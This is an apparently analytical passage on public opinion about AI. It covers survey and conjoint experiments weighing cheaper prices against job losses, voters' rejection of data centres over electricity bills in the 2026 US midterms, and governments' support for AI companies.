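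Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, covers only four countries but has more questions about work. The polling organisation More in Common surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. Google DeepMind supported the survey, and Jacobs works there as well as at Oxford. If Danes are more hopeful about AI than Britons, comparing the two countries cannot show whether this is because Denmark replaces much more of a laid-off worker's pay, as the compensation theory would suggest. Danes also trust their government more, and Britain has had nearly two decades of weak growth as well as the benefit cuts that Fetzer studied.

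Jacobs asked workers how large a guaranteed income would persuade them to give up their job. Most would leave for their full salary, but a fifth would stay even for 120% of it, and this share was about the same among low, middle and high earners. Workers who valued their job mainly for its purpose asked for a median of 80% of their pay, compared with 70% for those who valued it mainly for the money. But the average gap shrinks to about two percentage points, or $1,000 on a $50,000 salary, once Jacobs adjusts for income, occupation and country.

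Workers who valued their jobs mainly for the money held the most negative view of what AI would do to politics. But when people expected AI to damage jobs in their own industry, political pessimism rose most steeply among those who valued their work for its purpose, company or status. This fits Gingrich's finding that generous welfare states did not keep workers who lost out to automation from voting for populists. Jacobs points out that his results are correlations, and people who are gloomy in general may both expect the worst of AI and distrust the political system. His results also concern a hypothetical offer to leave, which may feel very different from a redundancy notice.

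### Disliking AI and voting on it

Dislike of AI affects elections only if people care about it enough to change their vote. Political scientists call the importance voters give an issue its salience. Most polls can't measure salience, because the pollster has already brought up the subject. The polling company Gallup instead asks people to name the most important problem facing the country. In *The Coming AI Backlash*, a 2026 article published by the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, McGuire reported that 46% of voters had negative feelings about AI and 26% had positive ones, but that AI did not appear on Gallup's list.

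By autumn the issue had become more political. In late September, 71% of people in a national poll preferred candidates who supported stricter guardrails on AI, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026). That figure doesn't show how much the issue mattered to them when choosing a candidate.

A simple model shows what else is needed. Suppose a voter compares two parties by adding up

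w × d

for every issue, where w is how much she cares about the issue and d is how much better she thinks one party would handle it. If she sees no difference between them on AI, d is zero, and AI has no effect on her vote however much she cares. Many Americans are in this position. In the AP-NORC poll 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. Other polls that month disagreed about who was ahead. A New York Times/Siena poll gave Republicans a small edge among voters, as Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, reported, while Quinnipiac's analyst said that independents were siding with the Democrats on AI. When the lead changes with the pollster, neither party owns the issue.

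Trump's own rating on AI is worse than his party's, with 67% of adults disapproving of how he was handling it. Those critics can punish him for it only if another candidate offers something different. Party loyalty also limits the electoral effect, as most of them would presumably vote against him anyway. Data centres are an exception, because a local ballot on one gives voters a direct choice.

McGuire predicts that AI will be the most important issue in the 2028 presidential election. He expects job losses, dangerous misuse and government surveillance to make it personal for voters. He doesn't think the state of the economy will protect AI companies, because productivity figures won't console people who lose their livelihoods. This is an informed guess by someone who wants stronger regulation, but it suggests how AI could quickly matter more to voters even if the share of people who dislike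 it, roughly the same since 2023, doesn't change.

A recession could make AI more or less prominent among people's concerns. In California, higher unemployment led people to name jobs more often and the environment less, and concern about dangerous AI models could fall in the same way. But people can blame AI, unlike climate change, for losing their jobs. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his main worry about AI was job losses, including his own, and he imagined self-driving trucks running on I-35 day and night. If a driver with that fear lost his job in a recession, he might well name jobs as the country's biggest problem, and whether he also had AI in mind would depend on what he blamed.

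## Survey experiments on AI, jobs and prices

Survey experiments can show how people weigh one effect of AI against another, because researchers randomly vary what each person reads. If researchers tell a random half of a sample that a new technology will halve the price of a car, the two halves will on average have the same ages, incomes, party loyalties and existing feelings about technology. Any large difference in their answers must therefore come from what they were told about the price.

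### How a conjoint experiment works

A conjoint experiment varies several things at once. Researchers describe a product, policy or event by a list of features, set each feature at random, and ask people to rate the result or to choose between two versions. Magistro, Loewen and colleagues (2024), in *Attitudes toward automation and the demand for policies addressing job loss*, used this method in a survey of 8,033 people in Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States in March 2022. Two-thirds of the respondents read that a manufacturer was bringing in a new computer-based technology. It could create jobs for AI and data specialists, but some assembly workers would lose their jobs and the rest would take a pay cut. Each person in this group then saw four cards like this one:

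| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a car | $25,000 | $20,000 |
| Number of high-skilled workers | 200 | 250 |
| Number of low-skilled workers | 200 | 50 |
| High-skilled worker's yearly pay | $100,000 | $125,000 |
| Low-skilled worker's yearly pay | $30,000 | $25,000 |

After each card, respondents rated how far they agreed that the company's decision was fair, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). On other cards, the price stayed the same or fell by half, the firm kept 150 low-skilled workers instead of 50, or it made smartphones, aircraft or vaccines. The features could combine in 288 ways, and each respondent saw at most four cards. But each price appeared with every mix of jobs and wages, so averaging thousands of ratings cancels out the effects of the other features. Halving the price instead of leaving it unchanged raised the average fairness rating by about 0.33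 points, from 3.19 to 3.52.

### Prices against jobs

The same calculation for the other features gives the weight that people put on each, which Magistro and colleagues list in their appendix.

| Change on the card | Effect on the fairness rating |
|---|---|
| Price falls by 20% instead of staying the same | +0.24 |
| Price falls by 50% instead of staying the same | +0.33 |
| 50 new high-skilled jobs instead of none | +0.08 |
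| 150 new high-skilled jobs instead of none | +0.10 |
| 150 low-skilled jobs lost instead of 50 | −0.08 |
| Low-skilled pay falls by $5,000 instead of $10,000 | +0.08 |
| High-skilled pay rises by $50,000 instead of $25,000 | No clear effect |

Halving the price improved the rating about four times as much as 100 extra layoffs reduced it, and a 20% price cut improved it about three times as much. On these figures, people would accept many job losses in return for cheaper goods.

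The design probably overstates the importance of prices, though. Some cards left the price unchanged, but every card included at least 50 layoffs, so the experiment compared a discount with no discount, but many layoffs only with fewer layoffs. People reacted more to whether there was a discount than to its size. A 20% discount raised the rating by 0.24 points, and a further 30 percentage points added only 0.09. If people react to layoffs in the same way, most of the drop in ratings comes from the first few layoffs, which the experiment could not measure.

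None of these effects is large. A card with the biggest price cut, the most new jobs and the fewest layoffs had an average rating of 3.60 (mild approval), compared with 3.09 (neutral) for one with the opposite values. Magistro and colleagues consider this a fairly big change for a single experiment, and think a sustained political campaign could shift opinion further.

People also have to notice a lower price before it can influence them. Magistro and colleagues asked respondents to work out from the first card how much cheaper the product had become and how many workers the firm had before and after. Halving the price raised the rating by 0.44 points among those who got both answers right and made no difference among those who got both wrong. The cards showed the old price beside the new one, but shoppers see only today's price and can't tell what it would have been without AI.

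In *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization*, Magistro, Borwein and colleagues applied the method to generative AI, which produces text and images. They surveyed 6,000 Americans and Canadians in November 2023 and described the design in a Foreign Affairs article, *The Coming AI Backlash*, which shares its title with McGuire's. Each respondent judged four of 81 scenarios, either all about AI or all about offshoring (moving work abroad). In one scenario, AI halved the price of smartphones, eliminated a quarter of factory jobs and increased data science jobs by 25%. In another, prices and factory employment stayed the same but customer service lost a quarter of its jobs.

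Across all the scenarios, people responded to price changes at least as strongly as to changes in employment. They also preferred AI to offshoring, although the scenarios described price and job changes for both, which suggests that they cared about where the work went as well as how many jobs disappeared. Support for AI fell when a scenario linked it to job losses, as Magistro, Borwein and colleagues (2024) reported in *Could AI Become a Substitute for Immigration?*

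The preference for AI over offshoring was strongest among Democrats, who were generally optimistic about AI even when it displaced workers. Republicans were more sceptical when it threatened jobs. By September 2026 the parties seemed to have switched positions, with Democrats much more likely than Republicans to think AI was developing too fast. Randomisation shows what influenced people's answers in November 2023, but their views can change afterwards.

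The state of the economy may have affected the results too. In March 2022, US unemployment was 3.6% and consumer prices were 8.5% higher than a year earlier. In November 2023, the figures were 3.7% and about 3%. People who worry about grocery bills and could easily find another job might care more about prices than about layoffs. Jobs might matter more than prices when unemployment is high, but no known study has shown people the same cards in those conditions. In late 2026, US unemployment is low and prices are rising faster than pay, which is closer to the conditions of 2022 and 2023. If the results still apply, people will quickly turn against an AI boom that raises their bills.

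### What political messages change

In the four-country survey, respondents who did not see cards read a short text instead. Half read a news-style account in which a long-serving employee predicted that up to 150 people would lose their jobs and the others would have to accept lower pay. They rated the fairness of the company's decision 3.23 on average. The other half read only that some jobs would go, others would appear and prices might fall, and their average was 3.68. Respondents who saw the cards, which gave exact figures, averaged 3.37. Readers of the vague text gave the highest ratings, probably because they imagined something better than the average card, on which 100 low-skilled workers lost their jobs and the firm hired 67 high-skilled ones.

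Magistro and colleagues also asked about eight government policies, including retraining, a basic income, job guarantees, trade barriers and a tax on companies that replace workers with machines. Support for each was about the same in all three groups. A company may therefore persuade people that its use of AI is fair without reducing their support for such a tax.

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) tested how politicians' messages affected 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. In a control group that read no message, 64% thought politicians should intervene on automation and AI, mostly because of job losses, a need for regulation or a general dislike of AI. About 45% were willing to sign a petition on Change.org. The other participants first read a statement by a fictional politician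 who was optimistic, pessimistic or balanced about the economic effects. The table shows the difference from the control group in percentage points.

| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | No clear change |

Battiston and colleagues conclude that making AI a political issue reduces people's willingness to act, and that this helps explain why parties had mostly avoided it. However, only the optimistic and balanced statements reduced willingness to sign. A politician's warning about AI raised demand for intervention to about 71% without reducing willingness to sign. When the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the respondents again about two months later, the statements no longer affected policy preferences.

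The survey closed the day before the 2024 US presidential election, in which AI policy was a "total nonfactor", according to McGuire. Politicians' reluctance to discuss AI did not last, and by the autumn of 2026 candidates were taking positions on it and towns were voting on data centres. The 2026 campaigns are consistent with the result about petitions, because a resident who can vote against a particular company's plan for a data centre nearby has more reason to act than someone reading a general statement about the future of work. The campaigns also don't show that talking about AI mobilises people, since candidates presumably talked about it most where voters already cared.

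Most people who read a statement moved towards the middle. Optimists were more influenced by the pessimistic message, and pessimists by the optimistic one. But the messages pushed opinions further apart among people who were neither working nor studying, people over 65 and those in jobs highly exposed to AI. Battiston and colleagues compared many groups, so some of these differences may be due to chance. If the finding about people neither working nor studying is real, the same messages could divide the public more in a recession, when that group is larger.

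### Compensation or restriction

*Why Populists Neglect Automation* (Chaudoin and Mangini, 2021) tested whether Americans would rather the government respond to job losses by helping those who lose out or by restricting the cause. Respondents read a realistic news article about layoffs at a car plant. The article randomly attributed the layoffs to American technology, foreign technology, a move to another US state or a move abroad. Respondents then said how much they supported redistribution, such as unemployment benefits, and restrictions, such as a tariff or limits on automation.

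People leaned more towards redistribution when American machines replaced the workers than when the jobs went abroad. They shifted towards restriction when the machines were foreign, and towards redistribution when the jobs moved to another state instead of another country. So people seem to have reacted to whether the threat was foreign as well as to whether it was a machine.

Chaudoin and Mangini explain this by economic nationalism, a wish for the country to be self-sufficient. Tariffs protect jobs and make the country less dependent on imports. Limits on automation also protect jobs, but hurt an industry in which the United States leads the world. Nationalists therefore agree on tariffs but are divided on automation, which gives populist politicians a reason to talk about trade. By April 2020, Donald Trump had used the words "trade" or "tariff" in at least 528 tweets, and "automation",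 "robot" or "technology" in 29.

If this is right, being American gives AI companies some protection from backlash, particularly while politicians describe AI as a race with China. People could react more harshly to a layoff that an employer blamed on a Chinese AI system. Chaudoin and Mangini expect that an influx of foreign technology might even increase demand for limits on American automation.

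A 2025 experiment by Anelli and colleagues had a different result. They showed workers videos of AI language models performing the most frequent core task in the workers' own occupations. According to Battiston and colleagues, this affected support for restrictions, such as an automation tax and AI regulation, but not for ordinary redistribution. The videos presumably increased support for restrictions, since they showed a threat to the viewers' own jobs. The two experiments could both be right, because readers of Chaudoin and Mangini's article were thinking about other people's jobs at a car plant. People may favor compensation when others lose their jobs but want restrictions when their own jobs are threatened. If so, demand for restrictions will grow as more people see AI do their own work.

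Earlier experiments have produced conflicting results on whether automation changes policy preferences. Magistro and colleagues list several that found no average effect, unlike Di Tella and Rodrik's experiment on trade protection, and note that the studies are hard to compare because their control groups differ. Some compare job losses from automation with no job losses, and others compare them with losses from offshoring or a fall in demand.

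Retraining is the most popular response in most surveys. In the November 2023 survey, support for it averaged about 4 on a scale from 1 to 5, followed by regulation and then social spending. Limits on immigration averaged 3.4 and trade barriers 3.2. Northeastern University's *Americans and Canadians agree* describes retraining as the top choice regardless of party. But the Foreign Affairs article reports that Republicans' support for immigration limits averaged 4.0, higher than their support for retraining. These averages are also weak evidence of what people would pay for, because the survey gave no costs for the policies.

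People's policy preferences also vary with how they expect AI to affect workers. Magistro divides respondents into "complementers", who think AI will make workers more productive and create jobs, and "substituters", who think it will replace them. Complementers tend to favour retraining and social insurance, while substituters tend to favour immigration limits and taxes on robots. *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, based on 6,056 Americans and Canadians, similarly found that people who saw AI as a threat preferred policies that delay job losses to ones that help workers adapt. This is a correlation, so it doesn't show that changing someone's beliefs about AI would change their policy preferences. If changing beliefs does change preferences, layoffs in a recession could increase demand for restrictions by turning complementers into substituters.

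An experiment at McGill University, led by the political scientist Leonardo Baccini, comes closer to testing how an ordinary recession differs from one in which AI takes jobs. The researchers showed 3,500 Americans short descriptions of 1,000 layoffs and randomly varied whether the cause was automation, offshoring or bankruptcy. People expected politicians to intervene when automation or offshoring had caused the layoffs, but not to the same extent when bankruptcy had. Since firms go bankrupt in every recession, the result suggests that a recession would increase pressure for limits on AI mainly if employers attributed their layoffs to AI.

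### Safety against innovation

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran a conjoint experiment in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Respondents saw pairs of proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war, and chose one from each pair. Each proposal aimed to strengthen either innovation or people's safety, came from either governments or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally.

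People chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than proposals aimed at innovation, or about 56% of the time compared with 44%. This understates their preference, because in about 43% of the pairs both proposals had the same aim, so the aim could not affect the choice. If those pairs split evenly, the share choosing safety when the two aims competed, x, satisfies

0.43 × 50% + 0.57 × x = 56%,

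which makes x about 61%. That is a clear majority, but much smaller than the 80% who preferred a careful approach in the Fox News poll, which surveyed only American voters and worded the choice differently.

The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, weaker in India, and not statistically significant in China. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in India and China may put more weight on growth from technology. This resembles the security theory, in which people demand rules once they feel secure enough to do so. But the seven countries differ in too many ways for the comparison to test that theory. India's and China's economies were also growing quickly, which might instead explain a relaxed attitude to AI. Within countries, people with high incomes, good educations and senior jobs cared less about safety than others did, the reverse of what the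 security theory predicts.

The proposals also did not mention that a safety rule might reduce employment or slow growth, so the experiment can't show how much growth respondents would give up for safety. A recession might change that amount even if a majority still preferred safety when no trade-off was mentioned.

### An experiment on the economy itself

All these experiments vary what people imagine. A respondent who reads about 150 layoffs still has her own job and finishes the survey ten minutes later. In a recession, she might lose hours at work, see friends laid off and spend a year hearing politicians assign blame. Her answers may also poorly predict what she would do. In Battiston and colleagues' survey, about 43% of respondents said they would sign a petition, but only around 3% signed one when the survey gave them a link.

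A simple equation shows what the experiments leave out. For each card,

rating = a + p × (price cut) − j × (jobs lost) + chance,

where a is a person's general attitude to the technology, p is the weight she puts on prices and j is the weight she puts on jobs. Magistro and colleagues estimated p and j in a particular month. The effect of a recession depends on how a, p and j change when unemployment rises. If a falls, people become less tolerant of AI even when it costs nobody a job. If j rises, they become less tolerant only of AI that does. The two changes call for different policies, since help for displaced workers might lower j but would probably do less for a.

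Researchers could measure both by showing the same cards to people in similar towns before and after a mine closed in some of them. Each person would also be invited to sign a real petition. For a random half of respondents, the cards would begin by describing a national economy with 4% or 8% unemployment and unemployment benefits either intact or cut.

This would let the researchers compare an imagined recession with a real one. If people in the towns with layoffs changed their answers in the same way as people who had only read about high unemployment, researchers could put more trust in imagined scenarios and use them to study interest rates and austerity, which they cannot vary in real life. If the two groups reacted differently, the existing experiments would be a poor guide to a recession.

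The sample would have to be large. Magistro and colleagues estimated the effect of 100 extra layoffs at 0.083 points, with a standard error of 0.016, from 5,302 people who saw four cards each. A survey of 2,000 people would give a standard error of about 0.026, and the difference between two such surveys would have a standard error of about 0.037. Researchers would then have an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 0.10 points, which would more than double the weight on jobs. Detecting a 50% rise would take about 12,000 people in each survey, or somewhat fewer if the same people answered both times.

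The closest project under way is smaller. The Russell Sage Foundation is funding Magistro to survey 2,000 people in each of four waves over 18 months. No existing dataset follows these attitudes over time, according to the foundation's *Tracking Americans’ Causal Beliefs about A.I. in the Workplace*. The surveys ask whether people expect AI to replace workers and to raise or lower prices and wages. If a recession began during those 18 months, the surveys could show whether these beliefs changed, but not whether the recession or new AI systems caused the change. A study comparing towns would also have to begin while unemployment was still low, because researchers can't find out after layoffs how people would have rated the cards before them.

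## The 2026 US elections and electricity bills

The survey experiments implied that people would turn against an AI boom if it raised their bills. In the elections of 3 November 2026, candidates across the United States told voters that the boom had raised their electricity bills. Output was growing fast and unemployment was low, but Democrats won both chambers of Congress from President Trump's party. They also took the governorships of Texas, Ohio, Georgia, Nevada and Iowa from Republicans, according to the Associated Press's *AI data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026), and many of the winners had promised to restrict data centres. The results leave little doubt that voters disliked data centres, but it is harder to tell whether this decided any races.

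### How data centres raise household bills

A grid needs enough power plants to meet demand on the hottest afternoon of the year, even if some sit idle most of the time. PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid in 13 states from New Jersey to northern Illinois, pays plants in advance to be available. It forecasts peak demand for a future year and holds an auction where plant owners name the price they need. PJM accepts the cheapest offers until it has enough capacity, then pays every accepted plant roughly the highest price it accepted. Utilities cover the cost and pass it on to customers, on top of the price of electricity.

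For 2024–25, PJM paid power plants $28.92 a day for each megawatt of capacity they promised. The price for 2026–27 is $329.17, more than eleven times as high, as Gioino (2026) reported in *‘People really effing hate data centers’*. For an illustrative household that uses 2 kilowatts when the grid is busiest, capacity would cost about $1.80 a month at the old price and about $20 at the new one.

A little extra demand can raise the price a lot, because new plants take years to build. Suppose existing customers need 100 units of capacity at $1 each. Data centres then need another five, and to get them the grid operator has to accept offers of $3, which becomes the price for everyone. The data centres pay $15, but the existing customers now pay $300 instead of $100. A data centre can therefore pay in full for the power it uses and still raise bills in another state. Bills can also rise before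 it opens, because the auction relies on forecasts.

PJM's independent market monitor estimated that data centres caused 63% of the price increase in the 2025–26 auction, or $9.3 billion, which customers paid through higher rates. The Institute for Energy Economics and Financial Analysis, a research group that favours clean energy, estimated that this added about $16 a month to the average household bill in Ohio and $18 in western Maryland. These increases are small compared with the extra $400 or so a month on a new $500,000 mortgage, but nearly every household gets an electricity bill.

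The Ohio Manufacturers' Association rejects the claim that data centres are to blame, Gioino notes. Even on the monitor's figures, 37% of the increase had other causes. Arguably, demand raised the price only because supply could not keep up, so whatever delays new power plants is also partly responsible. On a grid with spare generating capacity, a large new customer can even lower other people's bills, because it helps pay the fixed cost of the power lines. Data centres raised other customers' bills once capacity was short, much as AI investment crowds out other borrowers only when the economy is near full employment.

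### Ballot measures and candidates

In April 2026, Port Washington, a small Wisconsin city with a large data centre project, held the first American referendum against data centres. Voters approved limits on future projects by about two to one (Katzenberger, *Wisconsin city passes nation's first anti-data-center referendum*, 2026). In June, residents of Monterey Park, California, voted to ban data centres after complaining about noise, air pollution and electricity rates. The magazine *Governing* quoted Khara Boender of the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, as saying the vote signalled that the area was "closed for business", and not only to data centres.

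In November, voters in 10 states decided 41 ballot measures on data centres, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Supporters of limits won 40, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). Ohio held 21 of the votes and Illinois seven, Trapnell reported in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (2026). Granville and Piqua in Ohio banned data centres outright, while Sunbury, where Amazon plans one, banned those that use more than 25 megawatts.

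A town usually votes on data centres only after opponents have organised, so 40 wins out of 41 does not mean that nearly every American town would vote the same way. But in an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71% of Ohioans also favoured a temporary ban on building new data centres.

Several Democrats who won Senate seats had campaigned on data centres as a cost-of-living issue. Abdul El-Sayed in Michigan promised "no rate hikes" and held a rally in front of a site where OpenAI and Oracle were building. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown defeated the sitting Republican senator, Jon Husted, whom he called "the face of data centers". Brown wanted to end tax breaks for data centre companies and make them pay for the utilities they use. In South Carolina, Annie Andrews beat the Republican Darline Graham after running ads about "Data Center Darline". *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across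 the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that James Talarico, who won in Texas, had called for an end to the state's sales tax exemption for data centres.

Republicans moved the same way during the campaign. El-Sayed's opponent, Mike Rogers, backed a one-year moratorium on new data centres in August. In Ohio, the Democrat Amy Acton, who won the governorship, and her Republican opponent, Vivek Ramaswamy, both proposed moratoriums. Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the Florida governorship, proposed restrictions. Trump kept defending data centres, and posted in August that communities could only refuse them if they wanted to end up "backwards and poor".

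### Did data centres decide races?

Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) made the boldest claim, that the strongest supporters of AI were the most likely to lose. Newsweek had scored every member of Congress from 1 (AI sceptic) to 5 (AI booster), and found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by publication were boosters.

The figure means little without the share of boosters among all House Republicans, which Newsweek did not give. If 80% of House Republicans were boosters, 15 picked at random would include at least 13 boosters about 40% of the time. If only 60% were, that would happen about 3% of the time, and the result would be striking. The first case may be closer to the truth, since congressional Republicans averaged 3.64, a score Newsweek labels "Lean Booster", on the part of the scorecard that covered data centres. In the Senate, only two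 of the five defeated Republicans had booster scores. A better test would compare boosters with other Republicans who ran in similar districts.

Poll results depend on how the question is worded. In an October NBC News poll, 3% called AI data centres the most important issue facing the country. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported that they were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most crucial issue. These results are compatible because voters who worry most about the cost of living can also care about data centres, and may see them as part of the same problem.

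Many voters also seem to have seen a difference between the parties on data centres. An exit poll commissioned by Climate Power, an advocacy group, gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on the issue among voters in battleground races, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026). In September, by contrast, neither party had a clear lead on AI in general. But most Republicans also opposed having a data centre in their area, CBS News found, and still voted mainly for Republican candidates. In Ohio, a voter who wanted a moratorium could have voted for either candidate for governor.

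County results come closer to testing whether data centres affected votes. Fox News' *Red counties with data center projects swung away from GOP in midterms* (2026) describes a memo by Humans First, a conservative group that campaigns on AI safety, which compared 1,540 counties in 16 states. Counties with large data centres shifted 2.2 percentage points further towards Democrats than other counties in the same state, and the gap appeared in 14 of the 16 states. But the counties that attract data centres may have been changing politically for other reasons, so the group also looked at counties that Trump won by at least 20 points in 2024. Where companies had proposed data centres there but not yet built them, the gap was 1.1 points after allowing for past votes, population, race and recent trends.

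According to the memo, this is an association and not proof of cause, and one of its other results fits poorly with the rest. In strongly Republican counties with data centres, Republican vote totals fell 1.1% more than in comparable counties, while Democratic totals did not clearly change. In a county that normally votes 70 to 30 for Republicans, losing 1.1% of their votes would cut their lead by only about 0.5 points. The raw gap in these counties was 2.1 points, so most of it probably came from differences between the counties that were unrelated to data centres.

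The effect is modest even if the whole 2.2 points are real. If half of a state's voters lived in counties with data centres, the state would shift by 1.1 points. That could decide a very close race, but not produce a wave that carried Texas, South Carolina and Iowa.

In October, people living within 2 km of a data centre site were about six points more likely to support Democrats than people living further away, according to an Economist analysis quoted in Talking Points Memo's *Data Centers*. Six months earlier there had been no difference, which makes it less likely that these neighbourhoods had always leaned Democratic. Few voters live that close to a site, so a national poll reaches few of them and the six-point gap is uncertain.

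The evidence from advertising is mixed. Democratic campaigns and their allies spent $140 million on ads against data centres, Newsweek reported. Yet Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) notes that Democrats who emphasised data centres in their ads tended to do worse than those who didn't. Reason, a libertarian magazine that favours data centres, still thinks the issue mattered. It suggests that Republicans had also turned against data centres, which made it hard for Democrats to stand out. Another explanation is that candidates in difficult seats were more willing to try a new issue. Testing either explanation would require comparing candidates in similar seats.

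*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that pro-AI super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections, struggled to turn their spending into victories. Graham lost despite receiving $4.5 million from the AI industry, among the largest amounts any candidate got from it. This shows that the money could not overcome a bad year for Republicans, but not that it cost them votes, because donors put money into close races, and most close races go the same way in a year with a large national swing.

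The swing had other obvious causes. Trump was unpopular on almost every subject, and *The Data Center Revolt Foretold the Election Results* (Garofalo, 2026) lists high prices for groceries, housing and health care, the Iran war's effect on petrol, and the usual midterm losses of the president's party. Garofalo, who writes a newsletter against corporate subsidies, adds that few people predicted the scale of the victory. Young voters, the age group whose opinion of AI had soured most, were less likely to back House Republicans than they had been to back Trump in 2024, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). But slow hiring also hurts young people most, so the poll can't show whether AI contributed to the shift.

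Data centres most likely added a point or two to the Democratic vote nearby and gave candidates everywhere a vivid example of rising costs. Democrats would probably have won the House without the issue, but it may have tipped one or two of the closest contests. Aronoff (2026) makes that case for a surprise win in New Jersey's 2nd congressional district in *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?*

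### What voters were objecting to

In a Heatmap poll from the autumn, more than 70% of Americans said they would oppose a data centre in their area, and electricity prices were the most common reason. Researchers at the University of Massachusetts got a different answer in August, when they surveyed 1,000 adults and asked them to explain their views in their own words. In that survey, 65% were opposed, including 76% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans. Some 28% mentioned harm to the environment, often the loss of water, and 15% mentioned their quality of life, for example noise. The difference may come partly from how the questions were asked. People may pick bills when a pollster offers them as a reason, but think first of water and noise when they picture a data centre nearby.

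Higher bills and local objections to data centres probably both influenced voters, in different places. The Economist found that people living 2 km from a data centre moved further towards the Democrats than people living 20 km away. Both groups usually pay the same electricity rates, so higher bills can't explain the difference. Nor can they explain most of the gap between neighbouring counties. These comparisons reflect the effects of noise, land, water and the look of the place, but almost entirely miss the effect of bills, which rise for everyone on the grid.

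Data centres affect voters who live far from any site mainly through prices and taxes, so these voters' opposition is more likely to be economic. But PJM cannot be the whole explanation, because Ohio is the only one of the five states where Democrats took the governorship from Republicans that belongs to that grid. In Texas, the new agriculture commissioner, Clayton Tucker, told the Associated Press that ranchers everywhere feared for their water supplies. Pollsters class water as an environmental issue, but for ranchers it is also a cost of production.

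Higher bills do not seem to be voters' only objection to data centres. In October, Trump suggested that companies should pay communities a "dividend". Heatmap, an energy news site, asked 2,500 registered voters that month what one-off payment they would accept in return for a data centre near their home, and most said that no amount would be enough (*Data Center Developers Can't Pay People Enough to Accept Them*, 2026). Among those who would take the money, the median was about $10,000, which would cover Ohio's extra $16 a month for 52 years.

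A developer in Hazle Township, Pennsylvania, offered residents that sum, and some compared it to a bribe. People may refuse a hypothetical payment more readily than a real one, and a homeowner who expects her house to lose $30,000 in value has good reason to turn down $10,000. Even so, the refusal of any amount suggests that many people wanted a say over their surroundings more than they wanted compensation. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, also lists local control among voters' concerns.

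Voters also objected to the tax breaks that data centre companies had received. Texas's tax exemption for data centres costs the state a projected $3.3 billion, Ruddock reports. Matthew Rodriguez, who helped found a community group in El Paso, told her that rural counties understood who was paying for it, and that "the same people who are closing our schools" were giving billions to data centres. This is the closest the 2026 campaigns came to the British story of austerity. People might overlook a tax break in a good year, but they feel insulted by it when their school is closing, and their anger is as much about fairness as about money.

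Jobs played a smaller part than one might expect from the polls on AI. Edwards (2026) notes in *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown* that it was supporters of data centres who talked about jobs, along with investment and tax revenue. Fear that AI will replace workers may have made people more hostile to data centres, but pollsters reported neither that fear nor the danger of the models themselves among the reasons for opposing them. Humans First cares about AI safety, but the counties it studied were voting for governors and senators, and the towns were voting on land and power. A senator who reads the results as a demand for tests on AI models would be relying on other evidence, such as polls in which large majorities say they want the government to keep AI under control.

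Much of the opposition was therefore economic, but it concerned prices, taxes and local resources, which fast growth did not improve and in some places made worse. Parks reported in July, in *Data center popularity low across the political spectrum* (2026), that opposition to nearby data centres had risen among voters of all parties since January, while the economy was growing. A recession might soften opposition in towns short of work, as the security theory predicts. It would do less to lower household bills, at least at first, because PJM sets its capacity price in advance and customers would keep paying it after the recession began.

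## How governments have treated AI companies

Many of the candidates who won in November 2026 had promised to restrict data centres. The governments already in power, in the United States and elsewhere, had spent the previous two years mostly helping AI companies, under very different economic conditions. The table gives rounded official figures for 2025, the last full year.

| | Growth | Benchmark interest rate at the end of the year | Budget deficit as a share of GDP |
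|---|---|---|---|
| United States | About 2% | 3.5–3.75% | About 6% |
| United Kingdom | Just over 1% | 3.75% | About 5% |
| European Union | About 1.5% | 2% (euro area) | About 3% |
| China | 5% | 3% | 4% |

China's figures are the least comparable because its interest rate is a benchmark for bank loans and its official deficit leaves out much of what local governments borrow. In the United States, both growth and interest rates have risen since then.

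All four governments promoted AI. Britain and the EU hoped it would end slow growth, the Trump administration wanted to keep a boom going, and China needed new industries after a long property slump. Governments with weak growth and strong growth adopted the same general policy, so growth probably doesn't decide whether a government supports AI. It could still affect which rules a government gives up, but four cases are too few to measure that. Looking at when each government changed course and what had just happened is more informative.

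### The United States: from deregulation to voluntary checks

The second Trump administration has tried to speed up AI since it took office. Its tax law of July 2025 let companies deduct the full cost of equipment such as servers in the year they buy it and reduced federal spending on health insurance and food aid for poorer Americans. The law therefore helped AI companies invest while cutting some of the support that displaced workers might need.

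In *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, Trump credited America's lead in AI to its talent and its refusal to burden the industry with regulation, and claimed that deregulation had brought growth and investment. But he acknowledged that advanced AI created new national security problems, which prompted the order. According to Claims Journal's *Google, Microsoft to Give US Agency Early Access to AI Models* (2026), the administration's work on AI policy sped up after Anthropic announced in April that its Mythos model was good at finding cybersecurity weaknesses. The White House also opposed Anthropic's plan to give more organisations access to Mythos.

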